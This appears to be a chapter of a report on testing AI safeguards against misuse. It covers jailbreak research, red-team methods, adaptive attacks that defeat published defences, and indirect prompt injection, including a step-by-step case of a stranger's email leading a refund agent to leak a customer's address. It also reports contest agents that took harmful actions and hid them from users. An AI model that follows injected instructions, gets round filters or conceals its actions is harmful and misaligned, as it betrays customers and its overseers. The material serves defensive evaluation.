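Even a correct calculation applies only to the attacks in the test. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt will keep adjusting the attempt until it gets past that layer, then work on the next. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, does not recommend a best combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure their resilience to new attacks.

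### AISI's principles and GovAI's recommendations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has proposed five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. A rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop users from doing so. The developer then lists its safeguards under three headings. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.

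In the third step, the developer collects evidence, such as red-team results and automated tests, and has outsiders gather some of it or check it. The developer then sets a schedule for retesting, because new jailbreaks will appear. Last, it decides whether the evidence and the schedule together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement. Ideally, it also shows its reasoning to outsiders and publishes a version with sensitive details removed. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

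The order is sensible because a company that has seen its results will be tempted to choose a requirement that they meet. But the developer still sets its own requirement, and could follow every step and still choose a weak one. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* tries to address this by feeding the results into a model of how far the safeguards would deter real attackers. This is a better basis for a decision than a success rate alone, although it depends on experts' guesses about how much effort attackers are willing to make.

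A second weakness is that companies can follow the same steps and still publish figures that nobody can compare. In 2026 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made seven recommendations to fix this in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It wants developers to report results on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, along with the false-positive rate on harmless prompts. They should also report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model will do once someone has. GovAI also recommends stronger safeguards as models become more capable, fresh assessments when new findings emerge, and trusted access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight wherever restrictions are looser.

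Running the same test on several models can reveal differences that companies' own reports do not. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four leading models. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 had 63 universal jailbreaks, which cost about $58 each to find on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18, at about $278 each. With 500 combinations that experts had put together, the counts rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none in either test.

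Timm and colleagues treat a pass as a minimum standard, not proof of security, because their attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the target. Another weakness of shared benchmarks is that developers can train their filters on them. SecureBio limits this by releasing BioTIER only on request to AI developers and verified researchers, but the developers are the ones with a reason to train on it.

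GovAI also wants a separate result for each major deployment configuration, meaning each combination of model, safeguards and type of access available to customers. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable has extra ones for biology and cybersecurity, so a single jailbreak figure for the model would be wrong for at least one of them.

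GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all these parts and rate how well a deployment withstands different kinds of attacker. A combined rating that assumes the parts fail independently would repeat the 0.1% mistake, so whoever works out the details will have to measure how they fail together.

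## How failures are found: human testers and automated search

The outcome of a safeguard test depends heavily on who attacks the system. Outside experts with automated tools, for example, found universal jailbreaks that participants in Anthropic's bounty had missed. Large developers therefore use several kinds of human testers alongside automated attack programs.

### Staff, specialists, governments and crowds

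An in-house team knows the system best. Its members can read the standing instructions, switch off one layer at a time and attack versions nobody outside the company has seen. They also stay after the test ends, so they can make sure that old weaknesses don't return. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, ran a new round of attacks and planned to have staff available around the clock to deal with new findings. But in-house testers are paid whether or not they find anything, and they are likely to miss whatever the whole company takes for granted, because people who helped to write a policy tend to attack the cases they had in mind while writing it.

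A subject expert, such as a virologist or a fraud investigator, can tell whether a model's answer would work. Some apparent jailbreaks produce nonsense; a model may respond to a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones, according to a researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026). But experts are scarce, and sometimes even their opinion isn't enough. The UK AI Security Institute had to test some AI-written biology protocols in a laboratory to confirm its scoring, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert may also know little about attacking models and give up at the first refusal, so it makes sense to pair one with an experienced jailbreaker.

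A government team can test rival companies' products in the same way and draw on intelligence about real threats. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. Pay below senior leadership is capped at £145,000, and many of the staff left much higher-paid jobs at AI companies. The institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their models. It also concentrates on severe harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, so it won't find everyday failures such as a shop's chatbot giving refunds it shouldn't.

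A crowd contest attracts hundreds of people for a few days or weeks and rewards the most successful. Its main advantage is the variety of attacks it produces. *Gandalf the Red* reports that the organisers of a public game called Gandalf collected 279,000 attack prompts. However, entrants vary widely in skill. Bozdemir and Bertollo report in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* that 504 people registered for a ten-day contest by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box, and 217 took part. Nearly everyone solved the simple challenges, but only a small group got past the more complex defences. The number of entrants is therefore a poor guide to a contest's strength, which depends on a few highly skilled people whom the organiser can't be sure of attracting.

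Contest prizes needn't be large. Several leading entrants in an agent contest run by the UK institute and the security company Gray Swan won $5,000 to $10,000 each. Sorting the results can cost more than the prizes. One organiser told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a competition had produced over two million chats. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person about ten working years, so a program has to do most of the judging. Contestants also pursue whatever earns points, usually on a copy of the product, so they won't find a weakness that takes three months of account-building to exploit.

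A standing bounty is an open offer to pay anyone who reports a certain kind of jailbreak. It can alert a developer to attacks that are spreading online. The developer pays only for successes, though its staff must check the unsuccessful reports too. Rewards can be substantial, up to $15,000 in Anthropic's bounty. A lack of reports is hard to interpret. If none arrive for six months, the safeguards may be working, or the people who could break them may have better-paid work.

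### How many hours a jailbreak takes

The UK institute's red team attacked two leading systems released six months apart, looking each time for a universal jailbreak that would get help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and over seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

That ratio partly reflects the kind of attack each system required. The testers broke the first with a method that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. A developer can therefore make its system take much longer to break just by blocking known attacks, and this is worth doing because most attackers will try those first. The 10 minutes also show how quickly an attack can be carried out once someone has published it. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but a novice could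 skip that work by finding one online.

Seven hours of one person's time also costs little, about £600 at £145,000 a year. The expensive part is employing someone who already knows which attacks are worth trying.

Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break on biology but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Times also differ between developers, with some of their latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies warns that hours are "a pretty rough metric". The best figure a company advertises may apply to only one subject on one product.

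Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming cleverer. The institute's contest data support this view: across the models tested, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Developers who expect the next model to be safer because it understands more will probably be disappointed.

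The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its report. In 2026, The New York Times reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* apparently describes the same test. A jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

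The drop from seven hours in the earlier test to six in 2026 may not reflect weaker safeguards, because the two tests covered different subjects and the attackers had improved. Cybersecurity is probably harder to protect because so many of its users are legitimate. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated methods whenever defenders make progress. If an expert can do more in an hour than before, safeguards may have improved even when the number of hours stays the same.

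More recent figures use units other than hours. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold reduction. But nobody can convert that reduction into hours, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works repeatedly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives costs in dollars. Two models withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks, but the UK institute's experts might still have broken them.

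### What testers are told to look for

Two equally good testers may report different failures because they received different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, which reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined many categories of harm, while others never explained what counted as harm.

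The team then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK institute and the South Korean university KAIST. A language model rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next specified loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison. For each set, an attacker model wrote 100 attacks and tried them on five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

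| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly, moderately or narrowly | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Narrow instructions helped attackers find psychological harm but made physical harm harder to find. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the narrowest. Naming a notorious poison probably triggered refusals that a vaguer request avoided.

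All the testers were simulated, and a person who receives a bad definition of harm may ignore it. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the table suggests, because each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, and the texts differed in other ways. The four features of the instructions together explained about 6% of the variation in results, and adding the target model, the source text and the kind of harm raised this to only 10%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions "strongly shape" outcomes. That seems too strong a claim for the wording alone, although they found the same patterns when they repeated the work with a leading commercial model.

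Their case is stronger for the choice of harm. Changing the kind of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the 1.31 for changing the target model. If a red team reports few psychological harms, readers need to know whether anyone asked it to look for them. Developers should therefore publish the instructions with the results, or describe them if the full text would help attackers. A team can also hedge by giving its testers different instructions. The refund shop might tell one tester to obtain a customer's address by email, and another to cause any loss the shop would regret.

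### Who writes the public test sets

Developers who use a public set of test prompts also adopt its writers' choices. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse such sets, including 15 PhD students and one high school student. Twelve had created their own data, and ten had reused other people's, usually keeping the original definitions of harm.

Some of their accounts should worry anyone who relies on scores from these sets. One participant noticed that BeaverTails, a well-known collection, contained over 100 harmful actions but that most were rewordings of the same few. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from the widely used HarmBench because he disagreed with the labels. A third concentrated on illegal advice because he considered it more serious than fake news about celebrities. His choice is defensible, but a company that reuses his prompts may not know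 that they focus on illegal advice.

None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science, though several thought such experts would help. Nineteen had tested only single messages, never a conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that people who could continue a conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had let through under 10% of automated, single-message attacks. They used five or six messages per jailbreak on average. The comparison changes both the attacker and the length of the conversation, so it doesn't prove that people are better than programs. But it shows that a low success rate for single-message attacks is poor evidence of a chatbot's safety, because people use chatbots for conversations.

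The interviews reveal less about company red teams. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited people who had published or studied public datasets, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part. The study also left out work on images, code and security exploits. In-house teams may well test longer conversations and consult more experts, but much of their work is confidential.

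### Automated search as a loop

An automated search program repeatedly proposes an attack, runs it on the target, scores the result, and uses the score to choose the next attack.

Suppose a program is trying to make a test copy of the refund agent reveal a customer's address. It sends the agent 20 emails. Nineteen score 0 out of 10, but one makes the agent open the wrong customer's record, although the reply doesn't quote from it. The program gives that email 4 points and bases the next 20 on it. If it scored only complete successes, and one email in 10,000 succeeded, it would probably send thousands before any scored above 0. A good scoring rule is therefore as important as a good attacker. With a bad rule, the program can collect points for replies that only look harmful.

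The simplest automated test is a fixed suite of stored attacks, with no loop. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes several widely used tools that make such tests easy. Garak, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has dozens of categories of test and uses detectors to analyse the replies. Promptfoo reads its tests from a settings file, so a company can rerun them after every change to its product. It can also generate new attacks. Fixed suites are inexpensive to run and good at catching old weaknesses that have returned.

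In the next method, a language model reads the target's reply and the score, then rewrites the attack. Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit can do this over several turns and also works with images, audio and video. Feffer and colleagues tested how much the feedback helps. Their attacker model's first drafts failed when sent as written, but about 17% succeeded after an automatic rewriting procedure. Some programs keep many attacks instead of one, discard the weakest, and have the model make variations on the rest.

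Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model's weights after each batch of attempts to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The trained model can then reuse its attack strategies on new tasks, whereas a rewriting model has to keep what it learns in its notes or conversation. But training needs many scored attempts and more computing power, and a model that has found a strategy that works may stop trying others.

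In an agent-run campaign, a person describes the goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent selects the attacks, runs them, changes approach when they fail and writes the report. Dheekonda and colleagues work at Dreadnode, a security company that makes one such agent, which can choose from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring rules. They say the agent shortens weeks of work to hours, and report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout without any human-written code.

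The time saving is believable, because testers spend much of their week connecting tools and sorting results. The 85% figure is less impressive, because Llama Scout is an open-weight model and the UK institute found such models especially hard to protect. The agent also mostly combines already published attacks, so it saves labour but doesn't necessarily find anything new.

Automated attacks can nevertheless defeat well-protected products. In early 2026, an automated method beat the strongest filters that AI companies had deployed.

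### Twelve defences, tested again

Fixed suites of test attacks make defences look much stronger than they are. The best evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In most of the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded. The researchers used adaptive attacks, choosing a method for each defence and adjusting it until it worked.

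| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, itself found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Checks text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
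| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from a hidden task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The paper gives results for three of these defences against fixed attacks in the same test environment. As few as 1% of the attacks got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% got past MetaSecAlign, so a developer with only those figures would have thought the problem nearly solved.

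The gap is so large for two reasons. Developers often build a defence using the same attacks that later appear in the test, or similar ones. The attacks in a suite also can't adapt to the defence, whereas a real attacker would try another technique. If 1,000 prompts rely on ten techniques, a defence that recognises those ten will stop all 1,000, so the test is closer to ten observations than to a thousand.

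Many of the successful injections resembled ordinary workplace instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate email. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, the kind the refund shop will face most often.

The attackers in this study had advantages that a criminal might lack. They could use a great deal of computing power, because the aim was to learn whether each defence could fail, not how many resources that would take. When they attacked the detectors, their program received each detector's confidence score as well as its decision, which helped it identify the failed attempts that had come closest to working. A company can withhold that score from outsiders. The study also examined most defences one at a time, without account checks or bans. It used different tests for different defences,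 so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the twelve. The results do show that a near-zero score on a fixed test suite is almost worthless as evidence of security against a capable attacker.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who between them succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. On one subset of scenarios and defences, the participants succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. A single contestant might well have done worse than the automated search.

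### People and programs compared

Programs are better than people at broad, repetitive testing. They can try every request in 20 languages and repeat them all after the next update, while a person would get bored and careless. But a program searches only within the limits someone has set for it. A program set to extract addresses from the refund agent won't detect that the agent is rude to customers with foreign names, while a human tester probably would notice. Programs also produce many near-duplicate attacks, so the number of successful attacks can overstate how many weaknesses they have found. Four of the researchers who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues made this point about their own field.

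Published comparisons suggest that people are better than programs at finding new kinds of attack, though by less than it appears. Contestants beat the automated search in 2025, and the UK institute's experts invented the jailbreak that took them seven hours. Programs can discover strange inputs that no person would think of typing, but they usually start with methods that people devised. FAR.AI's tests show the value of human expertise, since combinations of techniques chosen by experts produced far more universal jailbreaks than random combinations did. This evidence is ageing quickly, however. Most of it predates the current models, which can do original security research, and the automated success against deployed filters in early 2026 suggests that the human lead may not last.

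The cost of automated testing depends on the method. A fixed suite of tests costs little more than the model's usage fees, which supports Srivastava and colleagues' view of automation as the remedy for slow and expensive manual testing. Automated search can cost more. One well-known method that uses a model's internal calculations takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single short string of text. Seven hours of an expert's time could easily cost less. Automated tests also need people to write the goals and check the results. Nasr and colleagues verified every successful attack by hand to make sure that their programs hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring system.

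Red-teaming is often most effective when people and programs work together. When The New York Times visited the UK institute, four experts were asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. After it refused, they switched to a custom algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually answered. The experts knew what to ask for and could recognise a dangerous answer, and the algorithm let them make far more attempts than they could have made by hand.

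The refund shop can copy this on a small budget. It could run a fixed test suite after every update and spend a weekend running a rewriting program on the five attacks that scored highest in its table. The rest of the money should go on a skilled tester who has read the agent's instructions and knows how its filters work. Nasr and colleagues also suggest that whoever builds a defence should first spend some time trying to break it. The developer who set up the shop's agent could do this in an afternoon at almost no cost.

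## Attacks through documents, web pages and tools

The refund shop's tester could start with email rather than the chat window, because one of the two highest-scoring attacks in the shop's table comes from a stranger who only emails the support address. This attack is an indirect prompt injection, which lets the stranger use access that only the agent has.

### Why a stranger can give an agent orders

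A language model receives a single sequence of tokens. The shop's standing instructions usually come first, followed by the customer's message and whatever the tools return. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model follows them only because its training rewarded it for doing so. Nothing in the model's design stops a sentence in an email from affecting its next action the way a sentence in the standing instructions would.

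Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites pasted visitors' text into database commands, so attackers typed commands into the name field. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. That solution doesn't carry over to language models, because a model has to interpret the data to do tasks such as answering a complaint.

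The shop also can't just tell its agent to ignore all instructions in emails, because the agent's job includes following some of them, such as a customer's request to send a replacement to her work address. The agent has to work out who may ask for what, and it often can't tell from the text.

As with the office assistant, the damage depends on the tools the agent can use. Qi and colleagues add that an agent's mistakes build on each other, because a bad early step affects the plan and the tool calls that follow.

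A user may never find out that an agent has been hijacked. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that most users see only the agent's final reply. A hijacked agent can do what the attacker wants and then report that everything went normally. Many products show a history of tool calls, but these histories are too long and complicated for most people to check.

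### From the inbox to a stolen address

Suppose someone wants the home address of a particular customer of the shop. He sends support an email that looks like a delivery query but contains text meant to make the agent look up the customer's order and include the details in its reply.

| Step | Safeguard that could act | How the attack might survive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives | A spam filter, and a check that the sender's address is genuine | He uses his own ordinary email account |
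| 2. The agent opens the email, and its text joins the model's input | A detector that looks for injected instructions | The text resembles a normal customer request |
| 3. The model chooses what to do | Training to rank the shop's instructions above the email's | Training makes obedience less likely but doesn't rule it out |
| 4. The model writes a tool call to look up her order | A lookup tool that returns only the sender's own orders | It can't, unless he controls her email account or the check has a bug |
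| 5. Her address joins the input, and the model drafts a reply | An output filter that looks for personal data | The filter can't tell whose address it is |
| 6. The model writes a tool call to send the reply | A pause for an employee to approve it | The employee approves it without reading it |
| 7. The reply leaves | Logs and alerts | It is too late for this customer |

The safeguard at step 4 is the best one because it doesn't have to recognise an attack, and it is also cheap. The shop's ordinary software compares the sender's address with the one on the order, and the model's output does not affect the result. The shop should still keep some of the other safeguards, since a programmer might add a second lookup tool and forget to include the check.

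Testers should try each step separately, as with any layered defence. For example, they can test the output filter at step 5 by placing an invented customer's address directly in the agent's input. They should also record how far each failed attack got. If the model obeyed the email and only the lookup tool stopped the attack, the test exposed a weakness in the model even though no data leaked. The attack may also affect later conversations if the agent saves part of the email in its notes on the customer.

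### What each defence guarantees

Some defences make the model less likely to obey a hostile instruction. Others limit what it can do if it obeys, and only these can offer a guarantee.

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It gives agents everyday tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from an agent's decisions about what to do. Two members of the CaMeL team had also worked on AgentDojo.

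| Defence | What it guarantees | Measured security | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions | Nothing | 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones beat MetaSecAlign | No figure from that test |
| Detecting injected text | Nothing | 8% of attacks succeeded in AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks beat four detectors 71% to over 90% of the time | Many false alarms, so the agent finished clearly fewer tasks |
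| Asking for confirmation | A person can stop the action, if software enforces the pause | Unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, though most were potential accidents | Interruptions, with no figure |
| Limiting the agent's tools | The agent can't use a tool it doesn't have | 7.5% of attacks succeeded in AgentDojo | Tasks fail if the agent needs a tool that it didn't foresee |
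| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't choose the actions, and data goes only where the rules allow | Follows from the design, if the rules are right | 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed, compared with 84% without it |

The AgentDojo figures for detectors and tool limits come from tests of 2024 models against fixed attacks, so they probably overstate how well both defences work. The results for training and detection under adaptive attacks come from the retest by Nasr and colleagues.

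Training is still useful because it reduces the number of attacks that other defenses must stop and, when it works, doesn't inconvenience the user. But developers can't predict which wording will get past it.

A confirmation step is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. OpenAI's policy in the table is only a set of instructions to the model, so an injection that overrides other instructions might override it too. It is much harder for an injection to get past a payment service that blocks any refund over £100 until an employee approves it. The employee can still approve something they shouldn't, as Microsoft's testers showed when they wore approvers down with repeated requests.

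In AgentDojo's version of tool limits, the model reads the user's request and picks the tools it will need before it sees any outside data. An agent asked to summarise a document would therefore have no tool for sending money. This doesn't help if the attacker needs only the tools that the task requires, which was true of 17% of the test cases. The refund agent has the same problem, because it must look up orders and send replies, and the man who wants the address needs the same two tools. The shop therefore also has to restrict what each tool will do for a particular sender.

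### How CaMeL separates data from control

CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs programs. Suppose the employee in the earlier example asks her office assistant to summarise a supplier's report and send the summary to her team.

The first model receives the user's request but never the report. It writes a short program that finds the report, gets a summary and sends the summary to the team. To get the summary, the interpreter running the program passes the report to the second model, which has no tools and can only return text. If the report contains an instruction to forward contracts to an outside address, the second model may well try to follow it, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no step for sending contracts.

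The interpreter also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks this record against the company's rules. One rule might allow the assistant to send internal files only to people who already have access to them. If an attacker changes a recipient's address, the interpreter can still block the email or ask the employee about it.

The guarantee doesn't stop the supplier's hidden text from making the summary false, since a summary has to depend on the report. A company can also write bad rules, or rules so strict that employees are asked for approval too often and stop reading the requests. In its designers' tests, CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, which matters more to a busy service than the seven-point drop in completed tasks.

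CaMeL also fits the office assistant better than the refund agent. The employee is a trusted user who states the task, so the first model can plan without reading anything hostile. The refund agent gets its task from a stranger's email, so the first model would have to read untrusted text in order to plan. The shop could still use the idea by having programmers write the plan in advance: extract the order number, check that the sender owns the order, look it up, and reply to the address on file. The model would fill in the details and write the reply, but no email could add a step. Unusual requests would have to go to an employee, because the agent couldn't handle them.

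### What the public contests measured

Gray Swan has run the largest public tests of these attacks. It sells testing to some of the developers whose models it ranks, so it has a commercial interest in the contests and their results. In the 2026 contest it hid the models' names, which at least stopped participants from favouring or avoiding a particular company.

The first big contest in attacking AI agents took place in spring 2025, and Zou and colleagues reported the results that July in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. When Zou and colleagues reused the best attacks as a test set, nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

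The 2025 contest included direct and indirect attacks. For the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues focused on indirect ones and worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. They built 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as email, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In each, the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as a message or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took that action. A language model then judged whether the agent's final reply hid what had happened.

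The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% | 45% |

These were the most and least resistant of the 13 models in the contest. Four of the 41 scenarios came from a trial round, which the first two rows exclude. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

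Attacks usually counted as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action, so the headline rates understate how often agents took such actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. If a shop's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, that is a privacy breach even if the agent reports it.

Averages can also mislead because they hide differences between scenarios. All the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 came from 13 of the 37 scenarios. If participants spread their attempts evenly, the success rate in those 13 was about 1.4% per attempt. An attacker who sent a hundred different emails would then have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once there, and almost none in the other 24. The average rate of 0.5% would suggest about a 39% chance in every scenario. A company needs to test its own product to learn which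 kind of scenario it resembles.

As participants made more attempts, the number of successful attacks on every model rose roughly in a straight line throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Attacks also transferred between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks rarely transferred in the opposite direction, and none of those that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One set of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zou and colleagues had found similar transfer a year earlier and warned that different AI systems could fail together. A company that uses one vendor's model to check the output of another's should therefore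 not assume that an attack will work on only one of them.

As the UK institute found, a model's ability doesn't reliably predict its resistance to attack, though models from the same developer tended to be similarly resistant. Training a model specifically against injections doesn't guarantee resistance either. Meta's SecAlign model was trained this way, but participants still succeeded against it more often than against the Claude and GPT models.

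Under the rules, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made the attacks easier. A stranger emailing the shop would have to find out or guess. But participants had only one turn, which made the attacks harder because they couldn't build on the agent's response. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off. Attacks on the open-weight model Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

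All of these models are now old, and developers can improve quickly. Dziemian and colleagues later added two models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The reused attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for its predecessor. We therefore can't use the contest to estimate how often attacks would succeed against an agent built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

Gray Swan opened a larger contest on indirect injection in October 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, up from $40,000 for the earlier contest. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. If skilled attackers are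 getting scarcer, a lower success rate in the new contest could be partly due to less skilled attackers rather than more secure models, though the larger prizes may partly offset the shortage.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools played some part. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies involvement.

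*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own report. In June, an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

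Binance's report doesn't explain how the attackers used the AI tool, as Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out. They may have fed it hostile text, which would be prompt injection, or just typed requests while posing as the engineer whose computer they controlled. Unless Binance publishes more, there isn't enough evidence to call the theft a $6.3 billion prompt injection.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The poisoned software, fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permission to deploy software were all familiar and did not require AI. Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his account of the attack's steps fits Binance's.

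The same test applies whichever explanation is correct. Testers should log in as an ordinary engineer and find out whether the company's assistant will let them use other people's machines, read stored passwords or deploy software. Any access the engineer wouldn't have without the assistant is a finding. Tight permissions would limit both an injection and a thief typing at an employee's keyboard, but a detector for injected text would do nothing against the thief.

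### Testing agents without harming outsiders

Testing a chatbot rarely affects anyone outside the test, but an agent under test can send real emails, spend real money and attack real computers. The team therefore has to build a test environment where the agent's failures do no harm.

For the refund agent, this means a copy of the mailbox, a database of invented customers, and a payment service that records refunds without moving money. The simulation needn't be elaborate. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, tool results came from prepared responses or from a language model simulating the service, and the screen-based tests used simple imitations of booking sites and approval pages.

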